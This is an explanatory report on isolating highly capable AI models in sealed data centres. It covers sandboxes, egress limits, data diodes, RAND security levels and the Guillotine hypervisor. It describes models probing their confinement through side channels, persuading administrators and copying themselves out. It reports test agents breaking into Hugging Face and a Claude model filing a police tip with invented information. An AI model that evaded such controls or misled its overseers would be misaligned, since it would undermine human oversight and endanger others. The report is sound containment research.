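# Whether isolating highly capable AI systems in restricted data centres limits catastrophic risk

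## What isolating an AI system means, and the argument for it

Isolating an AI system means using technical and physical barriers to limit what can pass between it and the outside world. Some researchers, investors and officials want companies or governments to isolate the most capable AI models in sealed or heavily restricted data centres, while the public continues to use weaker models. The investor Ian Hogarth called his version of such a site "the Island". Proponents hope that isolation would reduce the risk of catastrophe while keeping most of AI's benefits. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on how companies build these systems and how people access them.

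### How companies build a model and how people reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out close to random. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions, the predictions reflect a working knowledge of chemistry, law or programming. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers give the model tasks such as repairing a program or finding a fact on the web, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

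That later stage matters for isolation because the model has to run code and open web pages in order to learn. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as their developers intend. So a model can have working tools before this training is finished.

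Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working as a single machine. The chips exchange data constantly, so developers prefer to put them in one place, and OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) treats a fast and reliable network as a requirement for training. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at one such place, the Stargate facility in Texas, according to Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher interviewed in Nautilus magazine's *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. This concentration is part of what makes isolation conceivable, because a training site is an identifiable building with doors and a finite number of cables.

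Training an AI model produces a set of files. Companies seldom publish the size of their largest models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its maker's permission. A thief would also avoid most of the expense of developing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at close to a billion dollars.

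Running a trained model to get answers or actions is called inference. When a user types a question, it travels over the internet to a data centre that holds the model's weights. Chips there compute a reply, a word or part of a word at a time, and the data centre sends it back. The user never receives the weights. Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the weights so that anyone may download and run them. Inference also makes different demands on hardware from training, so Holliday and his co-authors propose that manufacturers switch to chips that run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones.

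A model by itself only produces output such as text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that treats some of that text as commands. The model writes a request to open a web page or run a program, the software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds. The software and the network it runs on therefore determine what the agent can access, and most isolation measures restrict one or the other.

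A policy of isolation would divide models into two tiers. Operators would isolate the most capable models and keep less capable ones in general use. Release schedules already produce a similar division. AI Frontiers observed that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before the public saw them. When GPT-5 went on sale in August 2025, OpenAI was holding back another model that had achieved gold-medal-level results in a leading mathematics competition, and it did not expect to release that model for months. Companies usually release such models eventually, but the proposal would make the division between tiers permanent.

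### Three things that "disconnecting" can mean

In September 2026, an OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously on X about getting a steady stream of comments asking why AI models could not simply be disconnected from the internet. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that the engineer thinks the public expects something much simpler than the reality. Part of the difficulty is that "disconnect" can refer to three separate measures.

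An operator can cut a model off from the internet, so that the model cannot open websites, send emails or log in to another company's server. The operator can also refuse requests from the public, or from everyone except a few vetted staff. Or it can prevent the weights from being copied out of the data centre, whether by a spy, a careless employee or the model itself.

A chatbot that cannot use the internet can still be reached through it. By OpenAI's count, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week in May 2026. If the company switched off web search and every other tool, the model could no longer open a page or send a message, but hundreds of millions of people would still ask it questions, about tax forms or laboratory protocols, and act on the answers. The weights would be no safer than before, because they would still sit on machines that accept requests from anyone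 with a connection. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argues that the weights have to be online, where hackers can try to reach them, because nearly all their social value comes from online use.

Other combinations are also possible. A company can deny the public any access to an unreleased model but let the model browse the live web while researchers test it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on a computer with no network connection. That copy can't connect to any other system, but other people already have the weights.

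The same step can also serve different purposes. In 2025 OpenAI began keeping internal systems offline unless somebody had explicitly approved a connection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which drew on Financial Times reporting, the purpose was to stop unauthorised leaks of the weights. At the time, OpenAI suspected the Chinese developer DeepSeek of having used its models to build competing ones. ChatGPT users kept their access. Isolation can also be meant to keep an agent from attacking other people's computers, and a measure that serves one of these purposes well may do little for the other.

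An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. The model cannot reach out over a network, remote users cannot send it requests, and the weights can leave only if somebody carries them out or finds a less obvious path. Perhaps people are so quick to use the term because an air gap affects all three. But nobody can offer an air-gapped model as an ordinary online service.

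### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass deaths or of a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Those comparisons give the right scale, but a catastrophe need not kill everyone. An engineered disease that killed tens of millions would also count.

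Companies often use the phrase "loss of control" for events much smaller than a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies it to any inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and also to autonomous conduct that would amount to theft, extortion, assault or murder if a person had done it. An agent that stole from one online shop would count, but this would be a catastrophe only if it led to mass deaths or if people could not regain control. The smaller events still matter as evidence of what a more capable model might do in worse circumstances. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in October 2026 that one of its models had sent a police tip form containing invented information, which ended up marked as spam, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Nobody came to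 serious harm.

Job losses, biased decisions and everyday fraud fall outside the definition. Isolation might reduce or worsen these problems, but its advocates do not base their argument on them.

### From thought experiment to company policy

Writers on AI risk were debating a "boxed" AI, one able to affect the world only by talking to human gatekeepers, long before any AI was capable enough to be worth confining. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who took part in the debate, recall in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* that the idea later came to seem "quaint" because companies were rushing to connect their models to everything. Interest in the idea revived in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the end of that month, security specialists were saying that air-gapped testing might be essential, according to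 *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026). On 9 October Anthropic announced tighter restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations. Days later a group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published an open letter asking organisations to air-gap cyber-capable models by default. The letter had 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it was training its frontier models without internet access.

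None of this amounts to the two-tier policy. OpenAI's October decision concerns research settings, which OpenAI expressly distinguishes from customers' use of its released models. A month later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It assigned containment in sandboxes (software environments meant to confine a program to approved resources) to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment to external deployment. A model therefore leaves its strictest confinement as it approaches public release, whereas a two-tier policy would keep any model above the line confined.

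The proposals also differ in how long they would keep a model isolated. The open letter's signatories wanted air gaps "initially", until an international body could standardise containment methods that allow more outside access. OpenAI likewise expects to keep training offline only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, but it has not described those safeguards. Advocates of a top tier could also accept an end date, but until then they want a model isolated because of its capability, even after its training is finished.

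### The argument in six premises

The case for the policy is seldom set out in full. Put as a series of claims, it runs roughly as follows.

1. *The worst harms need the model, its weights or its users to reach the outside world.* A model can contribute to mass deaths or a lasting loss of control by acting on outside systems itself, by falling into the hands of someone who runs a stolen copy, or by giving a user something dangerous to carry away. If every catastrophe has to pass along at least one of these routes, then closing or narrowing them reduces the danger. A single catastrophic route that bypassed all of them would be enough to refute the premise as stated.

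2. *Engineers can build barriers that hold.* The barriers have to withstand outsiders, including governments, who want the weights, and insiders with a grudge or a price. They also have to withstand the model, which may be better at finding security flaws than the people who designed its enclosure.

3. *Operators can make safe whatever they let out.* A sealed site that released nothing would be a very expensive way of producing nothing, so it needs a permitted channel, the route by which approved outputs reach people outside. Somebody then has to examine a drug design, say, or a long piece of software, and recognise anything harmful in it, including anything the model has taken care to hide. They also have to do it fast enough for the site to be worth running.

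4. *Society keeps most of the benefit from weaker models.* The thought is that drafting, tutoring, translation and ordinary programming do not need the strongest model in existence, and that the permitted channel can deliver much of what does, such as new medicines. How far this is true depends on where the line falls and on how much of AI's value lies just above it.

5. *The line between tiers lasts long enough to matter.* Models outside the sealed sites improve too, as do those of rival companies and other countries. If a freely available model matches the isolated one after a year, isolation has bought a year. That could still be worth having. AI Frontiers calls the interval before public release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms, for example, could use the newest models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. The premise is that the interval is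 long enough for such work, and that people actually do the work.

6. *Isolation creates no greater danger of its own.* A few closed sites would hold the most powerful tools in the world, out of public view and attractive to thieves. Whoever ran them would have an advantage over everyone else. The premise does not deny any of this. It claims that the added danger is smaller than the danger removed.

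If all six hold, isolating the top tier lowers the risk of catastrophe, with drawbacks that society can bear. A defender of the argument does not need the strongest version of each. For instance, barriers that sometimes fail may still be much better than none, provided the failures are not themselves catastrophic.

An advocate cannot adjust one premise without affecting the others. Widening the permitted channel helps society keep the benefits (premise 4), but it gives the people checking the outputs more to get wrong (premise 3). Setting the line higher, so that only a few extreme models fall above it, also spares everyday users the restrictions, but it leaves a larger number of capable models outside isolation. Setting it lower means that somebody else's public model will cross it sooner.

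The rest of this report first looks more closely at the barriers, since a software sandbox and a building with no outside cables offer very different protection. It then tests each premise in turn.

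## Degrees of isolation, from a software sandbox to an air-gapped building

Companies can isolate an AI system in at least seven ways, which are easiest to compare by what can still cross each barrier. A software sandbox may let almost everything through, while a shielded building with no outside cables lets through electricity, people and whatever they carry. Most serious designs combine several barriers because each one rests on an assumption that may be false.

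### Barriers around an agent

A sandbox puts a supervising program between the agent and the rest of the computer. When the agent asks to open a file or run code, the supervisor carries out the request only if it stays within the approved resources. Those resources can include an ordinary internet connection, so a sandboxed agent may still be online. The sandbox mainly protects the operator's other files and programs, for instance from an agent that deletes the wrong folder.

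This works only if the agent cannot find a flaw in the supervisor. That was a fairly safe assumption when agents were poor programmers. But Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, noted that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be confined.

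An operator can limit an agent's connection to a list of approved destinations, such as a public library of programming tools. A network filter then blocks every other address, but the agent can still send requests to the listed sites and receive replies. This should keep the agent from attacking a stranger's server or sending files to one, provided that the filter sees all the traffic and no approved site passes messages on to somewhere else. The second condition is hard to guarantee because many of the sites programmers find most useful let people upload files for others to download.

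Many tasks only require reading. For these, an operator can save a large number of web pages inside the facility and give the agent this copy instead of the live web, as OpenAI has done. When the agent requests a page, a machine in the facility sends the saved version. The agent cannot log in to a bank or post a message because it has no connection to the live sites. Information crosses the barrier only inwards, when the operator saves the pages.

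This setup assumes that the saved pages are harmless. Somebody may have planted text on a website hoping that a model will read and obey it, and the text can work just as well in a saved copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI sites, would require operators to hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area, where an automated system screens it and people review some or all of what is flagged. The draft describes reliable detection of such content as an open research problem and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An agent that obeys a planted instruction inside a closed site has nobody outside to contact, so the damage is more likely to be to the work inside.

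### Who the barriers have to stop

Sandboxes, approved lists and stored pages restrict an agent, but they do much less to stop a thief who wants the model's weights. How much protection the weights need depends on who the thief is. The usual scale comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation's study of how AI companies could prevent theft of their models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover of the building. They estimated which methods each category could carry out, and defined five Security Levels to match.

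| Level | Attackers that a site at this level can probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Access controls, access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
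| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output; specialised hardware at every external connection |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | No outside network connection, in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues |

The top two levels differ in how much effort the attacker puts in. The most capable states can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues envisage about a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

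RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about the strongest. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, the part that a policy of isolating the most capable models would rely on. RAND also suspects that its estimates are too low, since states keep their best methods secret. Each estimate covers a single operation, so a site that ten governments are trying to steal from faces worse odds than the scores suggest.

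Companies don't publish their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, scheduled talks on an SL3 standard and the SL5 draft for a July workshop. In the same month it published a first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which gives basic recommendations.

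RAND's security levels measure protection against theft of the model's weights. RAND's study did not cover misuse of legitimate access, so a model at an SL5 site could still answer a dangerous question from an approved user.

### Limiting how much can leave

An egress limit caps how much data may leave in a given time. In the strongest version, a hardware device on the outgoing line lets through a fixed number of bytes a day and blocks the rest. It doesn't inspect the data, so it works even if nobody has noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues put such a cap around each "weight enclave", the inner part of a site where machines have direct access to the weights, and treat it as the last defence if all the others fail.

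The cap works because model weights are large files. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion weights (also called parameters), each stored in one byte, for a total of about 1.05 TB. A 1 Gbit/s line carries 125 million bytes a second, so a thief with full use of it could copy the model out in 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours. Under a cap of 1 GB a day, the same theft would take about 1,050 days, or nearly three years. That gives the operators a long time to notice, and the model would probably be outdated by the time the thief had all of it.

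A site capped at a gigabyte of output a day can still send out about 250,000 answers, if each takes up 4 KB, or somewhat over a page of text. A research institute or a government ministry might never reach the cap.

A mass service would immediately exceed the cap on outgoing data. One 4 KB answer for each of 1.2 billion users comes to 4.8 TB, more than four times the size of the model's weights. If the operator raised the cap enough to send all those answers in a day, a thief could copy the weights out in a little over five hours.

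Adjusting the cap does not help, since the two quantities move together:

answers per day × days needed to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ size of an answer

In this example the right-hand side is 262.5 million. With a cap of 10 GB a day, the service could give 2.5 million answers a day and the theft would take 105 days. With a cap of 100 MB a day, the theft would take almost 29 years, but the service could give only 25,000 answers a day. No simple volume cap can therefore protect a service with a billion users.

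Thiergart and colleagues state that the weights have to be much larger than the outputs the site needs to send, and that where they are not, the operator needs other controls. To save bandwidth, they suggest that a site could delete the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer, or keep systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave. It could also send out only a high-level plan and have a less capable model outside carry it out. These measures help by shrinking the outputs, but a thief can shrink the weights too. Storing each weight in half a byte, usually at some loss of quality, would reduce the 1,050 days to 525.

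The cap also doesn't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the ideas behind a model, such as a better way of training it. A rival who learned such an idea would still have to pay for the training, but might build a better model than the one in the enclave. Dangerous instructions for a user would also fit under the cap.

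### One-way hardware and air gaps

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, one end of an optical cable has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so the receiving side cannot send a signal back, even if an attacker takes over all the software on both sides.

The protection a data diode gives depends on which way it points. If it points inwards, the site can receive data and the weights cannot leave along that cable. Useful outputs cannot leave that way either, and the operator has to trust or screen what arrives. If it points outwards, the site can publish results and outsiders cannot send it commands. The weights could in principle leave with the results, so the operator also needs to limit outgoing data.

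A site that answers questions must let questions in and answers out. The operator could use one data diode for each direction, with a separate checkpoint on each path. Information would then cross both ways, as it does over an ordinary connection, so security would depend mostly on the checkpoints. An intruder who got something past the incoming checkpoint still could not communicate freely with it, because every reply would have to pass the outgoing checkpoint.

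An air gap protects a site against the large share of attackers who depend on a network, but people, storage drives, paper and spare parts can still cross it. This protection depends on staff noticing anything harmful in what they carry, and on nobody having made an unofficial connection for convenience. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 methods of attack.

In May 2024 OpenAI objected that the term "airgap" was underspecified. It argued that somebody has to manage computing equipment, which requires access, and that an AI service is connected by nature. The company preferred what it called flexible network isolation, which would let AI systems work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks, with carefully designed management connections. It conceded that this would not suit internet-facing tools.

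OpenAI has since moved its frontier training offline, so we can't infer its present policy from the remark. But the complaint about the word was fair, as the SL5 draft shows. Thiergart and colleagues call their whole network air-gapped, though it may include several data centres and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. They also call the weight enclaves inside it air-gapped, though approved requests and answers pass in and out. Both descriptions make sense if the gap is between the network and the internet, or between the weights and the staff's other computers, but a reader might wrongly picture a locked room with no cables. The draft leaves open whether long-distance lines can withstand attack by a determined state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row. If they cannot, staff would have to carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives, and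 training one model across several sites might become impractical.

### A shielded building with controlled staff access

A computer with no network connection still gives off faint radio signals, and its power consumption changes with the work it is doing. A well-equipped eavesdropper can sometimes recover information from either. A shielded building blocks the radio signals and smooths the power supply, so little should leave it except heat and authorised deliveries.

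The SL5 draft borrows most of its requirements from the American rules for rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and may not bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and one of them must accompany any visitor, including a repair technician. Operations on the weights also need two people's approval.

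These rules protect against burglars, nearby eavesdroppers and a single disloyal employee. They assume that two cleared employees won't conspire, and that the company can tell whom to clear. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The rules also assume that the equipment was secure when it arrived. An attacker who altered a chip at the factory could bypass every other defence in the building. Current AI chips also have security gaps. NVIDIA's security features, for example, aren't designed to stop physical attacks.

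An operator can add an approved list to a running system in an afternoon, but adding a continuous metal shield to a finished data centre is much harder. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and the data centres now being planned are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. A government that wants to be able to isolate models in 2029 may therefore have to influence buildings whose construction starts well before then.

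### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 site that only runs trained models. This restriction makes the site much easier to secure, because training involves researchers who constantly change the code, whereas an inference site can run the same software for a long time.

The design first divides the system into separate areas, which the report calls realms. Data diodes control which way information flows, and fixed protocols govern what may pass between realms. This is meant to keep the weights, algorithms and users' data confidential and prevent tampering with them.

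A simplified example shows why partitioning helps. Suppose one realm receives questions, another holds the weights and computes answers, and a third releases the answers. The receiving realm is the most exposed because it handles material from outside. An attacker who takes it over can read incoming questions and perhaps send malicious ones, but cannot retrieve the weights from the inner realm over the one-way link. To steal them, the attacker would have to compromise the inner realm through questions that satisfy the protocol, then get the weights out through the releasing realm.

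This only works if the protocols have no loopholes, and RAND would use formal verification to establish that. Engineers first write a precise specification, for example that the receiving realm will pass on only messages of a certain form. They then prove mathematically that the program or circuit meets the specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. These proofs take a lot of work, and the work grows quickly with the size of the program, so RAND wants as few features as possible, each built for its purpose.

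A proof has limits that better engineering won't remove. It shows only that a component follows its specification, which may be incomplete. It also cannot establish that an answer is safe to act on. A protocol can guarantee that the site releases only plain text of a certain length, but that text could still contain a recipe for a weapon.

The same reasoning supports fixed software. Every update gives an attacker a chance to slip something in and would require somebody to check the proofs again. Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices for the same problem in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides that came out a little over four months before RAND's report. Comer works at RAND. They started with what the site must never lose and cut every step and feature it could do without. Their design is a custom-built data centre with fixed software, no networking and few people on site.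 Operators restrict what may physically enter, and users have to tolerate intermittent service and delays.

How much delay to accept may be the most important of these choices. Someone who can wait an hour for an answer doesn't need a permanent connection, and the operator has time to inspect what goes in and out. Comer and Young compare the result to a factory, where materials arrive and products leave. They see limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

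RAND says that organisations could build such a site today with proven technologies. But it also recommends that they begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is based on how the individual components have performed, not on experience with a complete site. RAND intends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make it unsuitable for general use.

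Two years earlier, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. The 2026 design is consistent with that judgement, since it removes most of the model's interaction with the internet. RAND also partly answers Thiergart's 2025 question of whether an SL5 site could run inference at all. It says such a site could, for a limited group of users who can tolerate the conditions.

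### Guillotine

RAND designed its site to keep attackers away from the model. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, treat the model itself as the attacker. They imagine a trained model studying its surroundings for a way to escape. Some defences work against both threats. An egress limit, for instance, slows a model that is copying itself as much as it slows a spy. But unlike an outside thief, who must first find a way in, the model is already running on the machines that confine it.

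Guillotine is a hypervisor, a program that runs other software in a confined space and controls its access to the hardware. Ordinary hypervisors share processors and memory with the programs they confine, so a program can sometimes work out what the hypervisor has been doing by timing its own operations. Mickens and colleagues worry that a capable model would use this kind of leak, known as a side channel, to learn how its confinement works.

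Their remedy begins inside the processor. The model's code runs on one set of cores, and the hypervisor on another set with its own memory. No wiring connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so no software flaw can give the model access to it. The hypervisor does have access to the model, and can pause it, read and change its memory, clear anything it may have hidden, run it one step at a time or cut its power. It can also prevent the model from creating new executable code, which should stop the model from rewriting the software it runs on.

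The next layer controls the model's interactions with everything else. To use the network or a disk, the model writes a request in a small area of shared memory and signals the hypervisor. The hypervisor reads the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and writes the result to the same area. The model needs permission even to use the specialised chips that do most of its arithmetic. This produces a complete record of what the model received, sent and computed. Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof that the hypervisor is free of common errors. If the hypervisor still detects an error in itself, it restarts with the model shut off.

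A Guillotine system would also identify itself to any computer it contacts, as a warning that the connection may involve a dangerous model. It would refuse connections from other Guillotine systems to keep models from helping to improve one another.

The next measures are physical and have six levels. At the standard level, the model may receive any input and send any output that the hypervisor's ordinary rules allow. On probation, it faces tighter restrictions or closer logging. A severed model keeps running but cannot communicate, so investigators can examine it. At the offline level, machinery cuts the power and disconnects the cables, which staff can reverse. The fifth level, "decapitation", damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them. The sixth, "immolation", destroys the whole installation by fire, flood or electromagnetic pulse.

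Seven administrators share control. Any three can move the model to a stricter level, but five have to agree to relax one. The software can tighten the restrictions by itself but can never loosen them. If the administrators' console and the hypervisor lose contact, the system goes offline automatically. The voting rule defends against a model that tries to persuade or deceive the administrators. If the model won over four of them, it still could not loosen its restrictions, and the other three could shut it down. If it won over five, it could loosen the restrictions and the other two could not shut it down, so the scheme assumes that at least three of the seven remain reliable.

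The last layer is legal. Companies have little reason to run a model on slower, more expensive equipment if their competitors don't, so Mickens and colleagues want laws that require it for dangerous models. Inspectors would visit in person to check the hardware and the kill switches. As an incentive, companies that complied would have less legal liability if something still went wrong.

Nobody has built Guillotine, which would require new processors. Mickens and colleagues give no measurements of how much the extra supervision would slow a model down. Their proposal also covers only finished models, although models in training already run code and use tools.

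More fundamentally, Guillotine depends on a way to recognise bad behaviour. Mickens and colleagues call this the misbehaviour detector and treat it as a black box. They suggest several options, such as looking for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity or filtering its outputs, but don't choose one. At the standard level, a great deal can pass between the model and the world, so if the detector misses a harmful output, the separate processors and kill switches won't stop it, even if they work as designed. RAND's design relies less on detecting bad behaviour because it allows less to pass between the model and the world, but this also makes the model less useful.

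The two designs could be combined, with a hypervisor like Guillotine inside a building like RAND's. The SL5 draft is a step towards this. Thiergart and colleagues regard a misaligned model as a new kind of insider threat and expect many of the defences against states to work against it too, but their first version has no measures specifically for it. Thiergart thinks no specification could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people. Strong containment could stop such a model from immediately copying itself out or taking over the data centre, and she thinks the extra time would be useful if people used it to find a better solution.

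## Which catastrophic risks isolation can reduce

The first premise is that a catastrophe requires the model, its weights or its users to reach the outside world. Read literally, this is true of almost any disaster that starts in a sealed site, because nearly all the victims would be outside it. But isolation helps against some routes to catastrophe much more than others, because useful products also have to leave the site and its staff go home every evening.

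### Six routes to catastrophe

Misuse by the public is the easiest risk for isolation to reduce. Suppose a small group wants to spread an engineered disease and needs expert help with one step. If the only model able to help serves a few hundred vetted researchers at a sealed site, the group cannot use it. Its members could still try a publicly available model or bribe one of the researchers, so some risk remains, and its size depends mostly on whether publicly available models really are less helpful.

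An intelligence service could also steal the weights and run the model without its maker's safeguards. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Egress limits, data diodes and shielded buildings mainly defend against this kind of theft. They are weaker against the developer, which Barnett thinks could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. A developer might want a spare copy, for instance, if it expected a government to close the site.

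A model might also do harm over networks on its own. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical rogue agent in a data centre that writes malicious software to exploit many previously unknown security flaws and spreads it over the internet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something similar on a far smaller scale. Without an outside connection, an agent would first have to get past the barrier or persuade someone to carry its software out.

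Isolation does much less to prevent harm from outputs that people accept and use. For example, a power company might test control software written by a sealed model, miss a hidden fault, and install the software across the grid, where the fault later causes a blackout that lasts for months. Whether the model made a mistake or planted the fault deliberately, it would not have needed to escape, because the site released the software on purpose. Advice that persuaded an official to do something disastrous would get out in the same way. Isolation helps in these cases only by giving inspectors a chance to check the output before its release.

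Locks and data diodes keep outsiders out, but they don't restrain the site's operators, who have legitimate access and decide what the model works on. A government that ran a sealed site could order its staff to use the model to plan an attack on another country's water supply or to seize power at home.

Finally, researchers at the site may develop more capable successors to the model without anything leaving the building. They could ask the model for a better training method, try that method on the site's own chips, and produce a new model that finds flaws in barriers its predecessor could not get past.

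Some losses of control might not involve the most capable models. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases in which an AI system deliberately resists its operators from accidents that no person or AI system intended. In one kind of accident, many agents react to one another faster than people can follow, as in a sudden stock market crash. In another, people rely on AI for so many years that they lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control. Everyday models could cause either kind, and if the loss of control lasted, it would be a counterexample to the premise as stated. Advocates of isolation can fairly reply that the policy was only meant for dangers from the most capable models, but this means its benefits are smaller.

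### How much risk might remain

To illustrate how these differences affect the total, suppose the top tier carries 100 units of catastrophic risk without isolation. Isolation greatly reduces public misuse, theft and autonomous action, but does not affect harmful outputs or misuse by operators.

| Route | Risk before | Reduction | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | 30 | 90% | 3 |
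| Theft of the weights | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| The model acting over networks | 25 | 80% | 5 |
| Outputs that people accept and use | 15 | 0% | 15 |
| Misuse by the operators | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **38** |

Isolation removes 62 of the 100 units of risk, which would be an excellent result for a single policy. Perfect barriers would still leave the 25 units that come from outputs and operators, so once the site exists, stronger barriers could remove at most another 13. Halving the risk from outputs and operators through better inspection and oversight would remove 12.5. In this example, an operator with decent barriers should probably put much of its next effort into inspection and oversight.

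The total depends heavily on the initial division of risk. Someone who worries mainly about theft and escape might choose shares of 30, 25, 35, 5 and 5, in the table's order, and the same barriers would then leave about 26 units. Someone who worries more about trusted outputs and powerful operators might choose 10, 10, 15, 40 and 25, which would leave about 72. Both the shares and the percentage reductions are guesses. Nobody has measured the shares, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since no AI catastrophe has yet occurred.

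Adding up the routes also assumes that closing one leaves the others unchanged, which may overstate how much isolation reduces risk. A criminal who can no longer use the model directly has more reason to bribe an operator, and an operator with no competitors has more power to misuse.

### AI research inside a sealed site

The table leaves out successors because they can increase every other risk over time. If research inside the site produced a model twice as dangerous by every route, the same percentage reductions would leave 76 units of risk. If the new model were also better at defeating its confinement, so that isolation cut the risk from autonomous action by only 40 per cent, the total would be 96, almost as much as the original model posed without isolation.

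Such a comparison is somewhat unfair to isolation, because companies would also develop successors without it, and an unconfined successor would carry 200 units. Research inside the site counts against the policy only if isolation leads to more of it, perhaps because officials approve a project in a sealed building that they would have refused elsewhere. That seems plausible, but there is no good evidence of how often it would happen.

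Barnett considers a model catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm directly, if it could substantially help to build a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. By this definition, a model with no access to a network or a laboratory may still be dangerous because it is good at AI research. He warns that developers may be especially tempted to build such models, since their danger is less obvious than that of a model that can attack a power grid.

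A site that only runs trained models, like the one RAND proposed, would prevent anyone from training a successor there. But Barnett thinks a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress through inference alone, by finding better algorithms. An egress limit would not stop those algorithms from leaving. Barnett reports that existing estimates of algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year in the computing power needed for a given level of capability. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 a year later at the slowest rate, or about 1,700 at the fastest, to finish in the same time. If a sealed model speeds up this progress and its ideas get out, developers elsewhere will find it easier to build dangerous models.

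Isolating a data centre does not restrict the research done inside it, so a policy that aims to limit catastrophic risk also needs rules for that research. These rules could ban training above a certain amount of computing power, or require outside approval before the model works on its own successor.

### Stopping an incident on known machines

Isolation can also give people time to stop an incident, a benefit the table does not show. Gruetzemacher focuses on incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He sorts responses to them into three classes by how much else they disrupt.

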